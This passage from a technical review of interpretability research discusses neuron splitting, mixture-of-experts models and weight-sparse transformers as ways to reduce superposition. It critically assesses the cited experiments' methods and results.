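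The random split still works, probably because a clause's inputs don't all have to go to the same sub-neuron. If two inputs go to one sub-neuron and two to another, each sub-neuron can detect its own pair and the output layer can add the results. This gives wrong answers when pairs from different clauses are on together, which may be why the random split does worse than the split by clause. The collision count is also imperfect because it measures what a neuron could respond to, and a dense neuron can ignore a clause by giving its inputs weights near zero.

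### Did interference fall?

Kong and colleagues then varied the numbers of neurons and clauses, training for the normal 25 epochs before and after the split. With 8 clauses, the gain shrank as they added neurons. With 8 neurons, it grew with the number of clauses up to about 16 and then levelled off. These results fit their view that the split helps most when many features compete for few neurons.

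They also measured interference directly, with the capacity formula of Scherlis and colleagues and with the average cosine similarity between the neurons' weights. A higher total capacity and a lower similarity should mean less sharing. The table covers networks that had 8 neurons before the split:

| Clauses | Capacity, dense | By clause | Random | Similarity, dense | By clause | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
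| 3 | 1.90 | 2.74 | 2.78 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 3.94 | 6.98 | 6.85 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 15 | 5.58 | 10.79 | 10.90 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 32 | 7.70 | 16.87 | 13.80 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

With 8 clauses, the dense network uses less than half of its maximum capacity of 8, which is more evidence that it isn't short of capacity. With 32 clauses, it uses nearly all of that maximum.

Both measures improve after the split, but they would improve somewhat without any learning. If two clauses have equal weights on a single neuron, each has a capacity of 1/2. Putting them on separate sub-neurons immediately raises both capacities to 1. Sub-neurons of the same neuron share no inputs, so their similarity is zero, and sub-neurons of different neurons share only some inputs. A random split therefore reduces the average similarity to less than $1/\alpha$ of its previous value before any further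 training. Measuring each network right after the split would show how much the later training adds.

Capacity also doesn't explain why splitting by clause works better than splitting at random. The clause split was consistently more accurate, but the two had almost the same capacity at 3, 8 and 15 clauses.

In a further analysis, clause-split networks shared fewer connections between clauses than dense networks did, and grouping inputs by their weights recovered the true clauses more often. Part of this difference also follows from the design, because the clauses determined which weights were zero. Kong and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

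### Image classifiers

For images nobody can list the features, so Kong and colleagues grouped input coordinates whose weights looked similar in the trained dense network and kept each group together. They compared this with a random split on FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) and two versions of ImageNet. The classifiers for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet received vectors from CLIP, an OpenAI model that had already processed the images. These are test accuracies in percent:

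| Dataset | Neurons before split | Dense | Grouped split | Random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 3 | 63.5 | 79.1 | 79.8 |
| FashionMNIST | 10 | 85.2 | 86.2 | 86.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 32.7 | 50.8 | 51.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 16 | 69.7 | 72.7 | 72.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 128 | 79.2 | 79.4 | 79.3 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 3 | 38.5 | 59.5 | 60.3 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 16 | 88.6 | 89.1 | 89.2 |
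| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 6 | 13.0 | – | 13.9 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 16 | 46.9 | – | 47.0 |

The gains are large in extremely narrow networks and almost vanish in wider ones. This may be partly because a classifier with 4 neurons has to derive its scores for all 100 classes from 4 numbers, and splitting each neuron in four gives it 16. The extra numbers would help however the inputs were divided, which is consistent with the grouped split doing no better than the random one. The collision analysis doesn't apply directly here, because it assumes that each feature has its own input coordinates, and a feature in a CLIP vector may be spread over all of them.

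For a fixed number of neurons, the split helps more when there are more classes. With 10 neurons, a random split added 0.8 points on 40 classes of CIFAR-100 and 5.9 points on all 100. When neurons and classes increased together, from 10 neurons and 40 classes to 25 neurons and 100 classes, the gain stayed at roughly 1 to 2 points. This supports the idea that the gain depends on the number of neurons relative to the demands of the task.

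Kong and colleagues also trained a classifier together with the network that processes the images. Some of the largest gains in this setup are misleading. With 8 neurons and 512 inputs to the classifier, accuracy rose from 1.0% to 42.3% with the grouped split and to 14.9% with the random one. Guessing would also give 1.0%, so the dense network had not learned anything, and the split fixed a failed training run.

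The most informative control drops the rule that sub-neurons of the same neuron must have different inputs. Each gets as many connections as before, but at random, so they can overlap. On CIFAR-100 with CLIP vectors:

| Neurons before split | Dense | Overlapping inputs | Separate inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7 | 51.0 | 50.9 |
| 8 | 57.8 | 64.8 | 65.8 |
| 16 | 69.7 | 71.8 | 72.8 |
| 32 | 76.4 | 76.0 | 77.1 |
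| 128 | 79.2 | 79.1 | 79.4 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from giving sub-neurons separate inputs, which reduces collisions, and not from widening alone. This is true for networks with 32 or more neurons, where the gains are small. But with 4 to 16 neurons, the version with overlapping inputs achieves most or all of the improvement.

Collisions also don't explain why separate inputs are better. The expected number of collisions is the same in both versions, and the paper notes that its analysis doesn't require separate inputs. A more likely reason is that overlapping connections lose more of what the dense network had learned. At $\alpha = 4$, they would leave an average of at least 31% of the trained incoming weights out of every sub-neuron, regardless of how large those weights are. The separate version loses only the smallest weights, in step 4.

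A second control, DropConnect, chooses a new random set of connections at every training step and uses all connections at test time. It did worse than the dense network at every width.

The earlier Kong and colleagues split the network, the better it finally performed, so keeping the dense network's weights may not matter much overall. One alternative is to train a wide, sparse network from the start. In *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?* (2020), image networks of this kind became more accurate as they were widened with the number of weights fixed. Beyond some width, accuracy fell because such sparse networks were hard to train.

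On CIFAR-100, splitting each neuron of a 32-neuron network in four gave about the accuracy of a dense network with 1.2 times as many weights. A network split with the 2:4 pattern scored 61.7%, compared with 61.9% for an unrestricted random split and 53.9% for the dense network. All of these networks are far smaller than a language model, and Kong and colleagues leave transformers to future work.

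### Choosing which neurons to split

Researchers split neurons to improve accuracy long before anyone connected this with superposition. Wynne-Jones proposed a method in 1992, and Liu, Wu and Wang (2019), in *Splitting Steepest Descent for Growing Neural Architectures*, worked out which neurons are worth splitting. Their method adds weights, since both copies keep all their inputs. A neuron with parameters $\theta$ becomes the average of two slightly different copies:

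$$\sigma(\theta,x)\;\to\;\tfrac12\,\sigma(\theta+\varepsilon v,x)+\tfrac12\,\sigma(\theta-\varepsilon v,x)$$

The copies move in opposite directions, so to first order their effects cancel. What remains depends on how the neuron's output curves as its parameters change:

$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,v^\top S\,v,\qquad S=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\Phi'(\sigma(\theta,x))\,\nabla^2_\theta\,\sigma(\theta,x)\big]$$

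Here $\Phi'$ is the rate at which the loss changes with the neuron's output. If $S$ has a negative eigenvalue, splitting along the corresponding eigenvector lowers the loss, even where ordinary training has stopped making progress. If all eigenvalues are positive, no split into nearby copies lowers the loss, however many copies there are. The effects of splitting different neurons add up, so one can rank the neurons by their lowest eigenvalue and split those where it is most negative.

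On a task of recognising spoken keywords, a network grown this way reached 95.4% accuracy with 283,000 parameters, while the best previous network reached 94.9% with 414,000. In a network for handwritten digits whose neurons correspond to example images, the method tended to split blurry images first, each into two clearer ones. This suggests that a neuron with several meanings may be a good candidate for splitting. But the formula measures only whether replacing a neuron with two copies would lower the loss, which could also happen for a neuron that represents a single meaning poorly.

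### Splitting a unit by what feeds it

Other methods split units in trained image models to make them easier to understand, and leave the model's output unchanged. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) assumes that if a neuron responds to two unrelated things, different neurons in the previous layer are responsible for each. For each of the 100 images that activate a neuron most, it multiplies the activation of each neuron in the previous layer by its effect on the neuron under study, then clusters the resulting vectors. For a linear layer, these vectors contain the same products of inputs and weights that Foote uses for neuron embeddings.

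In ResNet-50, a common image network, this separated lipstick from wild boar in one neuron and letters from killer whales in another. Only a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons in the layer Dreyer and colleagues studied seemed clearly polysemantic. The images within each cluster were more similar, as measured by CLIP, than when they clustered the layer's activations instead. But CLIP is an imperfect measure of similarity. For one neuron that responded to triangular shapes, it separated toy windmills from dog ears, although the neuron was probably detecting the same thing in both.

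In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) built new units, called channels in this kind of network, whereas the clusters only label a neuron's responses. One ResNet-50 channel responded to digital clocks and cauliflower. They made one copy without the inputs that mattered mainly for cauliflower and another without those that mattered mainly for clocks. Both copies include the shared inputs, so adding the copies together would count those inputs twice. A third channel therefore computes the shared part, and the network subtracts it once to restore the original value.

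Across all the channels split this way, the copy for the first concept had 114% of the original activation on new images of that concept and −9% on images of the second. The copy for the second concept had 125% on new images of its own concept and −21% on images of the first. The method needs class labels and handles only two concepts at a time.

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) removes both restrictions and applies the idea to DINOv2, an image transformer. It clusters a unit's inputs as PURE does, but determines the number of clusters automatically. If an input coordinate contributes much more to some clusters than to the rest, only the sub-units for those clusters receive its weight. Otherwise, all sub-units get an equal part. The parts always add up to the original weight, so the sub-units sum exactly to the original unit.

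The table compares DUNE with two of the strongest SAEs they tested. Coherence measures how similar a unit's top images are, and the description score measures how well a single concept predicts the unit's activation on all images:

| Units | Coherence | Description score | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% |
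| Archetypal SAE | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% |

The original units may be an easy baseline because they are the outputs of a layer that turns 3,072 values into 768, like a down matrix, and such outputs have no privileged basis. DUNE builds its sub-units from the 3,072 neurons that feed into this layer. Including those neurons in the comparison would show how much DUNE adds to them. Bağcı and colleagues also note that sub-units of different units can represent the same concept, and that many sub-units are active at once.

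DUNE keeps the model's accuracy because it adds the sub-units back together before anything else uses them. It could produce (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0) for neuron A, just like fixed-parameter expansion. A researcher could then tell "the" from a bracket, but the rest of the network would still receive a 3 for both. Fixed-parameter expansion passes the two values on separately, so later layers can learn to use the difference. However, the network then needs more training and is no longer the one the researcher set out to understand.

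## Models trained with experts: are their neurons simpler?

Many current language models have experts from the start. Each expert learns only from the tokens that the router sends it, so its neurons could end up with fewer meanings. Results from small networks give some support for this. In trained language models, researchers can often read a concept from a single neuron of an expert, whereas in an ordinary (dense) model they need several. But they searched far more neurons in the expert models, and they tested each expert only on tokens that its router had already sorted.

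### Experts in a toy model

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, divided the compression network of Elhage and colleagues into experts. Each expert $e$ has its own matrix $W^e$ with $m$ rows, and a trained router picks the $k$ experts with the highest scores. Every chosen expert tries to restore the whole input, and the network adds up the attempts:

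$$x' = \sum_{e\,\in\,\text{top }k} w_e\,\text{ReLU}\big((W^e)^\top W^e x + b^e\big)$$

The weights $w_e$ come from the router and add up to 1.

The capacity formula from the theory section, applied to one expert's matrix at a time, measures how much room a feature gets in that expert. A capacity of 1 means the feature has a dimension of that expert to itself. If only one expert runs, features in different experts can't interfere. In a test with 20 features, a dense network with 6 dimensions represented 10 of them, and a network of three 2-dimensional experts represented 8.

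The main comparison uses 100 equally important features and keeps the total at 20 dimensions:

| Network | Dimensions per expert | Experts active | Dimensions active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 20 | – | 20 |
| 4 experts | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 experts | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 20 experts | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The dense network had the most features per dimension, and this ratio fell towards one as the number of experts grew. The dense network also had the lowest loss, by about 0.03 to 0.08, though the gap shrank with more experts. A network that uses only a quarter of its dimensions on each input can be expected to have a somewhat higher loss.

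Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that superposition decreases as the share of active experts decreases. In this comparison the share barely changes (25%, 20% and 25%), so the number or size of the experts must be responsible for the difference. In another experiment, they lowered the share by adding experts of the same size while still running only one. Features overlapped less there too, but those networks also had more dimensions in total.

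The measure itself is slightly ambiguous. It is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_e p_e\,\frac{\lVert W^e\rVert_F^2}{m}$$

where $\lVert W^e\rVert_F^2$, the sum of the squared weights, is roughly the number of features the expert represents. Chaudhari and colleagues describe $p_e$ both as the probability that the router picks expert $e$ and as the expert's average weight in the output. The probabilities add up to $k$, so the formula gives an average over experts. The output weights add up to 1, in which case dividing by $k$ makes the result 2 times smaller for 10 experts and 5 times smaller for 20. The step from the dense network to 4 experts, where $k$ is 1, doesn't have this problem.

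They also use "monosemantic" for features that overlap little, and point out that this doesn't guarantee neurons with one meaning, since the features may still lie at an angle to the neurons' axes. The only exception is experts with a single dimension, since these have just one neuron.

In principle, enough experts can remove superposition entirely. If at most 5 of 100 features are ever active together, one could build an expert for each of the about 75 million possible sets of five, and each expert would have a dimension for every feature it receives.

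With realistic numbers of experts, the router's starting weights largely determine which features an expert keeps separate. Chaudhari and colleagues tried three sets of starting weights in a network with 4 experts, 5 dimensions each and 20 features of unequal importance. When each expert started with one feature, it gave only that feature its own dimension. When the first expert started with the five most important features, the second with the next five and so on, the first expert kept four of its five features separate and the other experts kept none separate. When each expert started with a random group of five, it kept only the one or two most important features in its group separate.

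They then trained 200 larger networks, each with 100 features and 10 experts of 10 dimensions. Half started with standard random weights and half with groups of features assigned to experts. This is how many features each expert kept separate:

| Separate features | Experts, random start | Experts, assigned start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 461 | 335 |
| 1 | 387 | 382 |
| 2 | 138 | 227 |
| 3 or more | 14 | 56 |

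Even with the assigned start, an expert with ten dimensions kept only about one feature separate on average. When an expert had one separate feature, the router sent inputs containing only that feature to that expert 67% of the time after a random start and always after an assigned one. So experts can specialise in a feature and still hold most of their other features in superposition.

### Probing trained language models

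Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, compared 6 dense language models with 6 that have experts. They probed the values that enter the down matrix using $k$-sparse probing, which tests how well $k$ neurons can identify a concept. Their 58 concepts include parts of speech, elements of code, parts of formulas in LaTeX (a typesetting language) and simple properties of text such as capital letters.

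1. For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them with the concept and half without.
2. In the dense models, they trained a probe on every layer. In the expert models, they trained one on every expert, using only the tokens that the router sent there.
3. They repeated this for $k$ = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64.
4. For each concept and each $k$, they kept the best layer or expert and reported its F1 on held-out tokens.

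With a single neuron, experts often came close to a perfect F1, while dense models with about as many active parameters did much worse. The gap narrowed as $k$ increased. Experts did better on nearly every concept in all four categories, and the dense models' scores varied more from concept to concept.

More total parameters could explain this, so Herbst and colleagues also compared two OLMo models with about 7 billion parameters each. OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about 1 billion of its parameters per token, scored higher than the dense OLMo-7B. Models that run a smaller share of their experts also scored higher. Mixtral 8x7B, which runs 2 of its 8 experts, scored clearly lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of 128, but still higher than its dense counterparts.

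### How the search favours expert models

An expert model could win this comparison without having simpler neurons, because the probes have more to choose from. The layer sizes that Herbst and colleagues list make it possible to count:

| Model | Layers or experts to choose from | Neurons in total | Share of tokens each receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B (dense) | 16 | 0.13 million | all |
| OLMo-7B (dense) | 32 | 0.35 million | all |
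| Qwen3-4B (dense) | 36 | 0.35 million | all |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1,024 | 1.05 million | 1/8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 256 | 3.67 million | 1/4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 | 4.72 million | 1/16 |

OLMoE and OLMo-7B have equal total parameters, but OLMoE has three times as many neurons because each has fewer weights. Matching total parameters therefore doesn't control for the number of neurons. That number alone can't explain the differences in scores, since Mixtral has almost as many neurons as Qwen3-30B-A3B but scored lower. However, Mixtral also has far fewer experts, and each receives a larger share of the tokens.

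Choosing the best of many experts also favors lucky scores. An expert of Qwen3-30B-A3B receives on average 312 of the 5,000 tokens, and a quarter of these, 78, are for testing. If every probe only guessed, the best of 6,144 independent probes with 78 test tokens each would get about 71% right, while the best of 36 dense layers, with 1,250 test tokens each, would get about 53%. Guessing would almost never produce a near-perfect score on 78 tokens, but some experts will receive far fewer. A probe that guesses on five test tokens has a 1 in 32 chance of getting them all right, and Herbst and colleagues don't mention a minimum number of tokens.

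The F1 score is another problem because the two classes are balanced only before the router divides the tokens. Suppose 90% of the tokens that reach an expert are determiners. A probe that always predicts "determiner" then has a precision of 0.9, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.95. On the balanced tokens of a dense layer, the same probe has an F1 of 0.67. Keeping the best expert for each concept favours experts that receive mostly positive examples. Herbst and colleagues describe no rebalancing after the division, so the near-perfect scores at $k = 1$ may partly be due to how the router divides the tokens rather than to the neuron.

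*Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) avoids this problem. It compares OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral with dense models of similar active size, using 20 concepts that describe what a user wants from an answer, such as a formal or casual style. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so a probe that always gives the same answer scores only 50%. It also uses about 50,000 tokens per class, which makes a high score by chance much less likely. The expert models still did better, most clearly in the OLMo and Qwen families, and the gap remained wide when the probe used only one neuron.

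This makes it unlikely that the advantage comes only from unequal classes or small samples. But Islam and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the best of many components favours expert models, especially at $k = 1$. They chose the best component by its test score and reported that same score. Testing the chosen component on a third set of tokens would have given an unbiased score. They also warn that the dense and expert models differ in their training data.

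Islam and colleagues' exception for Mixtral concerns a different measure. They fine-tuned each model to follow user preferences and trained a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that builds one dictionary for two models, on the activations before and after. They then took the dictionary items that belonged almost entirely to the fine-tuned model and calculated how much each contributes to reconstructing the original model's activations relative to the fine-tuned model's. A ratio near zero means that fine-tuning added something new. The ratio was lower for OLMoE and Qwen3 than for their dense relatives, but higher for Mixtral than for the dense Llama 2 13B. Islam and colleagues conclude that such comparisons work only within a model family. The ratio is also weak evidence about polysemantic neurons, because an item can be new to the fine-tuned model and still spread over hundreds of neurons.

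### Describing whole experts

Herbst and colleagues also propose interpreting whole experts instead of neurons. For each expert, they took the 20 short passages in which its output was largest, along with the next tokens it made more likely. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote a one-sentence description from these, then used it to identify which 10 of 20 new passages belonged to the expert. They did this for every expert in 14 layers of three models, and most descriptions had an F1 above 0.8. For example, one OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX formulas, and another completes terms from role-playing games.

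The passages used to write the description and those used to test it all come from the 40 strongest activations. An OLMoE expert processed on average about 250,000 of the 2 million tokens in the sample, so a good score is weak evidence that the description fits most of them. Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same weakness, on a smaller scale, in lists of top examples.

The role-playing expert shows how much such a description can leave out. The router mostly sends it common words like "and" and "of". Herbst and colleagues measured how far the mix of tokens an expert receives differs from the average for its layer, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap). This expert scored 0.10 for the tokens it receives and 0.42 for the tokens it makes more likely, so it is probably more specialised in its output than in its input. Its effect on common words outside role-play, such as an "and"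 in a cookery book, remains unknown.

Some failures appear to involve experts with several meanings. One expert completed "i.e." in 11 of 20 passages, and its description covered only such abbreviations. In the other passages, it completed file paths, web addresses, and words like "jungle" and "Answers" from their first letters. Completing text from its first characters may count as one task, but that task is much broader than the description.

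Herbst and colleagues also had Gemini write sentences designed to activate particular experts. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, an expert active on "the" should make "room" more likely. They tested 30 OLMoE experts with 20 sentences each and ranked each expert's direct contribution to the target word among all 64 experts in its layer. In most cases the expert ranked first or among the top eight. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so any expert that runs and favours the target word is automatically among the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, the tested expert did not run in 80% of cases, compared with 87.5% for a randomly chosen expert. The test is good evidence that the descriptions predict routing, but weaker evidence that they explain what an expert computes.

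### Architectures designed to be interpretable

Several groups have changed the design of the experts to make each one simpler. *Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) does this by using a very large number of tiny experts. It builds the dictionary learning behind SAEs into the training of the language model, so there is no separate network that reconstructs activations with errors. Each layer has 262,144 experts, but its parameter count grows only with the square root of the number of experts. Combining parts can make such growth possible, since pairing each of 512 parts with each of 512 others gives 262,144 combinations from 1,024 parts. The number of experts the router chooses varies. In an example published with the paper's code, 11 are active for "of" and 102 for "County".

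To test whether experts hold separate knowledge, Park and colleagues edited the model's knowledge of particular subject areas and languages, and reduced toxic output, without harming general performance. Unlike probing, this is a causal test. It shows that related knowledge sits in experts that one can change separately. It doesn't show that each expert has one meaning, because an expert for several unrelated topics in biology would also pass the test. Preserving general performance during editing also doesn't show how much accuracy the design loses compared with a dense model.

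Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, start from the observation that wide networks with few active neurons tend to have more interpretable ones. Such networks are expensive to train directly, but a layer with experts is mathematically a wide layer in which the router switches off most neurons:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{E} g_i\,W^{i}_{\text{down}}h^{i} = \big[W^{1}_{\text{down}}\;\cdots\;W^{E}_{\text{down}}\big]\begin{bmatrix} g_1h^1\\ \vdots\\ g_Eh^E\end{bmatrix}$$

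Here $h^i$ contains the neurons of expert $i$, and the weight $g_i$ is zero unless the router picks that expert. With 8 experts of 1,000 neurons each and one expert active at a time, this is a layer of 8,000 neurons in which at least 7,000 are zero on any given input.

Their model, MoE-X, adds ReLU inside the experts, so that few neurons of a chosen expert are active, and a router that favors the experts whose activations would be sparsest. Yang and colleagues tested it on chess, where one can check a neuron against facts about the board, and on ordinary text. They report performance comparable to dense models, a perplexity better than GPT-2's and neurons more interpretable than SAE features. GPT-2 is an old and weak model, so beating it doesn't show that the design would be competitive at a larger scale. The results don't isolate the effect of routing either, because MoE-X also encourages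 sparse activations inside each expert.

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, replace the feed-forward layers of a finished model, much as Sparse Expansion does, but they train the replacement. Their main comparison is with transcoders, which are wide layers that learn to imitate the original layer's output with only a few active neurons. A transcoder with $K$ active neurons can only add up $K$ fixed vectors, which limits its accuracy. In their alternative, Mixture of Decoders, each active expert is a whole matrix:

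$$y = \sum_{n} a_n\,W_n^\top z, \qquad W_n = D\,\text{diag}(c_n)$$

The vector $z$ contains the values of an ordinary dense set of neurons. A gate scores all experts and keeps the $K$ highest scores as $a_n$. All experts share the matrix $D$, and each adds only a vector $c_n$, which rescales the coordinates of the output. If the shared part gives (4, 2), an expert with $c_n$ = (1, 0.5) changes it to (4, 1). An expert's matrix has the same rank as $D$ if $c_n$ contains no zeros, so the outputs of a single expert can span as many dimensions as those of $D$.

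This makes it feasible to have 21,490 experts per layer in the smallest version of GPT-2 and 86,015 in Llama 3.2 3B. Each replacement layer in GPT-2 still has 37.7 million weights, as many as the transcoder, compared with 4.7 million in the original layer.

At all tested values of $K$, four language models predicted text better with Mixture of Decoders than with transcoders or with skip transcoders, which add a direct linear connection from input to output. Reconstruction errors were up to ten times smaller, and performance hardly depended on how many experts were active. The experts did about as well as transcoder neurons on 34 probing tasks and in tests that strengthened one unit and looked for a common theme in the generated text.

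Even at the same $K$, a layer of experts can be harder to explain than a transcoder. A transcoder with 32 active neurons outputs a sum of 32 fixed vectors, while the output of 32 active experts also depends on every entry of $z$, whose entries may be as polysemantic as the original neurons. Someone could know what every active expert means and still be unable to say why the layer produced a particular vector. Oldfield and colleagues also found that one expert tends to perform a transformation common to all tokens, which leaves even more of the computation without a specific label. Their method preserves accuracy well and adds units that track concepts, but it leaves the dense neurons in place.

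### Can experts be told apart?

For interpreting individual experts, it matters whether training leads to a particular set of experts or whether many different sets would predict equally well. In *When Does Sparse Routing Help?*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) study an idealised case in which the data come from a known number $N$ of true experts plus normally distributed noise, and a statistician fits a model of the same form to $n$ observations. The separation $\Delta$ is the smallest average difference between the predictions of any two experts.

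Predicting the data well does not require separation. The error in the fitted distribution shrinks at a rate of about $\sqrt{\log n/n}$ however similar the experts are. Recovering the individual experts is harder:

| Experts active on each input | Upper bound on the recovery error, apart from constants |
|---|---|
| all $N$ | $\Delta^{-(2N-2)}\sqrt{\log n/n}$ |
| $K$, at least two | $\Delta^{-(2K-2)}\sqrt{\log n/n}$, in regions that occur often enough |
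| one | $\sqrt{\log n/n}$ |

With eight experts and a separation of 1/2, the factor in front is $2^{14}$ (16,384) if all eight are active and 4 if only two are. If the experts form well-separated groups, the size of the largest group replaces $N$ in the first row.

The difficulty arises when similar experts are active together. If one of two equally weighted experts predicts 0.9 and the other 1.1, the data look almost the same as if both predicted 1. An error in one expert can therefore mask an error in the other, which can't happen when only one expert is active.

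This gives some theoretical support to the idea that running fewer experts makes them easier to study separately. But the bounds are only upper limits, and Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether they could be tighter. The result for one active expert concerns the function that applies to each input, so recovering a whole expert also requires working out which functions in different regions belong to it. The theory also doesn't require an expert's function to be simple, so it would apply equally to an expert full of polysemantic neurons.

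### Simpler neurons or fewer kinds of input?

Neuron A from the first section shows why the probing results are hard to interpret. If a router sends all code to a different expert, an unchanged copy of the neuron in the prose expert identifies determiners perfectly. Herbst and colleagues test each expert only on its own tokens, so their procedure would count this copy as less polysemantic.

For some purposes that is the right way to count. Someone watching a running model can see which expert is active, and can conclude from neuron A and the router together that the token is a determiner, just as easily as if the neuron had changed. But some of that information comes from the router, so a description of the neuron alone would be incomplete.

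Training may change the neurons as well. In the toy networks, features that go to different experts no longer have to share dimensions, and the overlap within each expert falls. Experts in a language model also learn only from their own tokens, so they can use a neuron's weights for distinctions that a dense layer would have no room for. But the extra room might equally go to new features, as it does in the scarcity theory when a layer becomes wider. The average toy expert with ten dimensions kept only one feature separate, which suggests that routing alone removes much less superposition than the near-perfect probe scores would imply.

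An experiment that needs fairly little compute could separate the two effects. One could cluster the inputs to a dense layer, as Sparse Expansion does, run the probes on the original neurons within each cluster, and keep the best cluster for each concept. To make the search equally large, one would use the same number of neurons, clusters and test tokens for the dense model as for the expert model. Because the weights stay the same, any improvement over the usual dense probes would come from dividing the inputs and from the search. Only a remaining advantage for expert models over these dense clusters would be evidence that training with a router makes the neurons themselves simpler. Neither Herbst and colleagues nor Islam and colleagues report this comparison.

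## Do sparse weights make a model easier to interpret?

Routing limits which inputs reach a neuron, but the neuron can still have thousands of nonzero weights. Weight sparsity removes most of these connections, leaving fewer to check when working out what the neuron computes. Whether this makes a model easier to interpret seems to depend on how it became sparse. Small language models trained with sparse weights from the start have much simpler circuits than ordinary models, though they need far more computation. Pruning a trained model has not yet made one clearly easier to interpret, and several studies of pruned models instead test whether interpretability tools built for the original model still work.

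### Training with sparse weights

For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. A zero weight could come back if a later step made it large enough. They started with a dense model and gradually lowered the number of nonzero weights, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at many points in the network, because they found that a little activation sparsity helps.

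Sparse weights should make a model easier to interpret because dense models contain many connections that do nothing useful. Suppose one neuron writes its feature into the residual stream along (1, 0), and a later neuron reads an unrelated feature along (0.5, 0.87). The two directions overlap, so the first neuron affects the second with an effective weight of 0.5, even if the two features never occur together. An article in the online journal Transformer Circuits Thread calls such connections interference weights. They make a model's computations hard to follow even for someone who knows every feature. Leo Gao writes in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that the big advantage of weight sparsity is the absence of interference weights.

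To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens, and looked for the smallest circuit that can do each one:

1. Every neuron, every attention channel, and every read from or write to a coordinate of the residual stream counts as a node. Every nonzero weight between two nodes counts as an edge.
2. Each node gets a switch. Switching a node off freezes it at its average activation over the training data.
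3. An optimiser sets the switches to minimise the loss on the task plus a penalty for each node that stays on.
4. The circuit is the smallest set of nodes found that reaches a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model that predicted Python code about equally well. The sparse model's circuits had roughly 16 times fewer edges. Switching off only a circuit's nodes ruined the model's performance on the task, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient.

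However, sparse circuits are simpler when measured by edges instead of nodes. If 10 nodes feed into 10 others, a dense model has 100 edges between them, while a sparse model in which each node reads from two others has 20. Both circuits have 20 nodes, but the sparse one would be easier to trace.

### How a model closes a string

The clearest example is the circuit that closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges and works in two steps.

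In the first feed-forward block, one neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. The first neuron determines where a much later attention head attends, and the second determines what it copies. At the position where the string should end, the head therefore attends to the opening mark and copies a positive or negative value, which raises the probability of the matching closing mark.

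The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have only 41 edges to the rest of the model, 9 of which belong to the circuit. Gao and colleagues hope that someone could have found such a circuit by following the weights, without knowing the task. They are less hopeful about two other circuits they worked out by hand, whose corresponding parts have between 100 and 1,500 edges.

One of these circuits counts how deeply a list is nested to decide whether to close it with one bracket or two. An attention head detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all preceding tokens, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.02 among 100, so the circuit should fail on long lists. Gao and colleagues tested this prediction on the whole model, without removing any nodes, and the model failed as predicted.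 Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Predicting an unexpected error in the full model is much better evidence for an explanation than a low loss in the pruned circuit.

### What sparse training costs

At a fixed model size, removing more weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both. Each neuron then has fewer connections, and there are more places to put them. So interpretability and accuracy conflict at a given size, but a larger model can have more of both.

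The main obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of comparable ability, both in training and in use. Hardware is part of the reason. An NVIDIA H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on the units that multiply dense blocks of numbers, but about 60 trillion on its other units, which can handle zeros in arbitrary places. Gao and colleagues don't expect unstructured sparse models ever to match dense ones in efficiency, and they found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

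Sparse weights also don't guarantee neurons with one meaning. Neuron A from the first section needs only two nonzero weights to respond to both determiners and brackets, and Gao and colleagues' models usually leave each neuron at least four. Some nodes in the string circuit had the same single meaning across all the training data, but others did not. In more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, although much less than in dense models.

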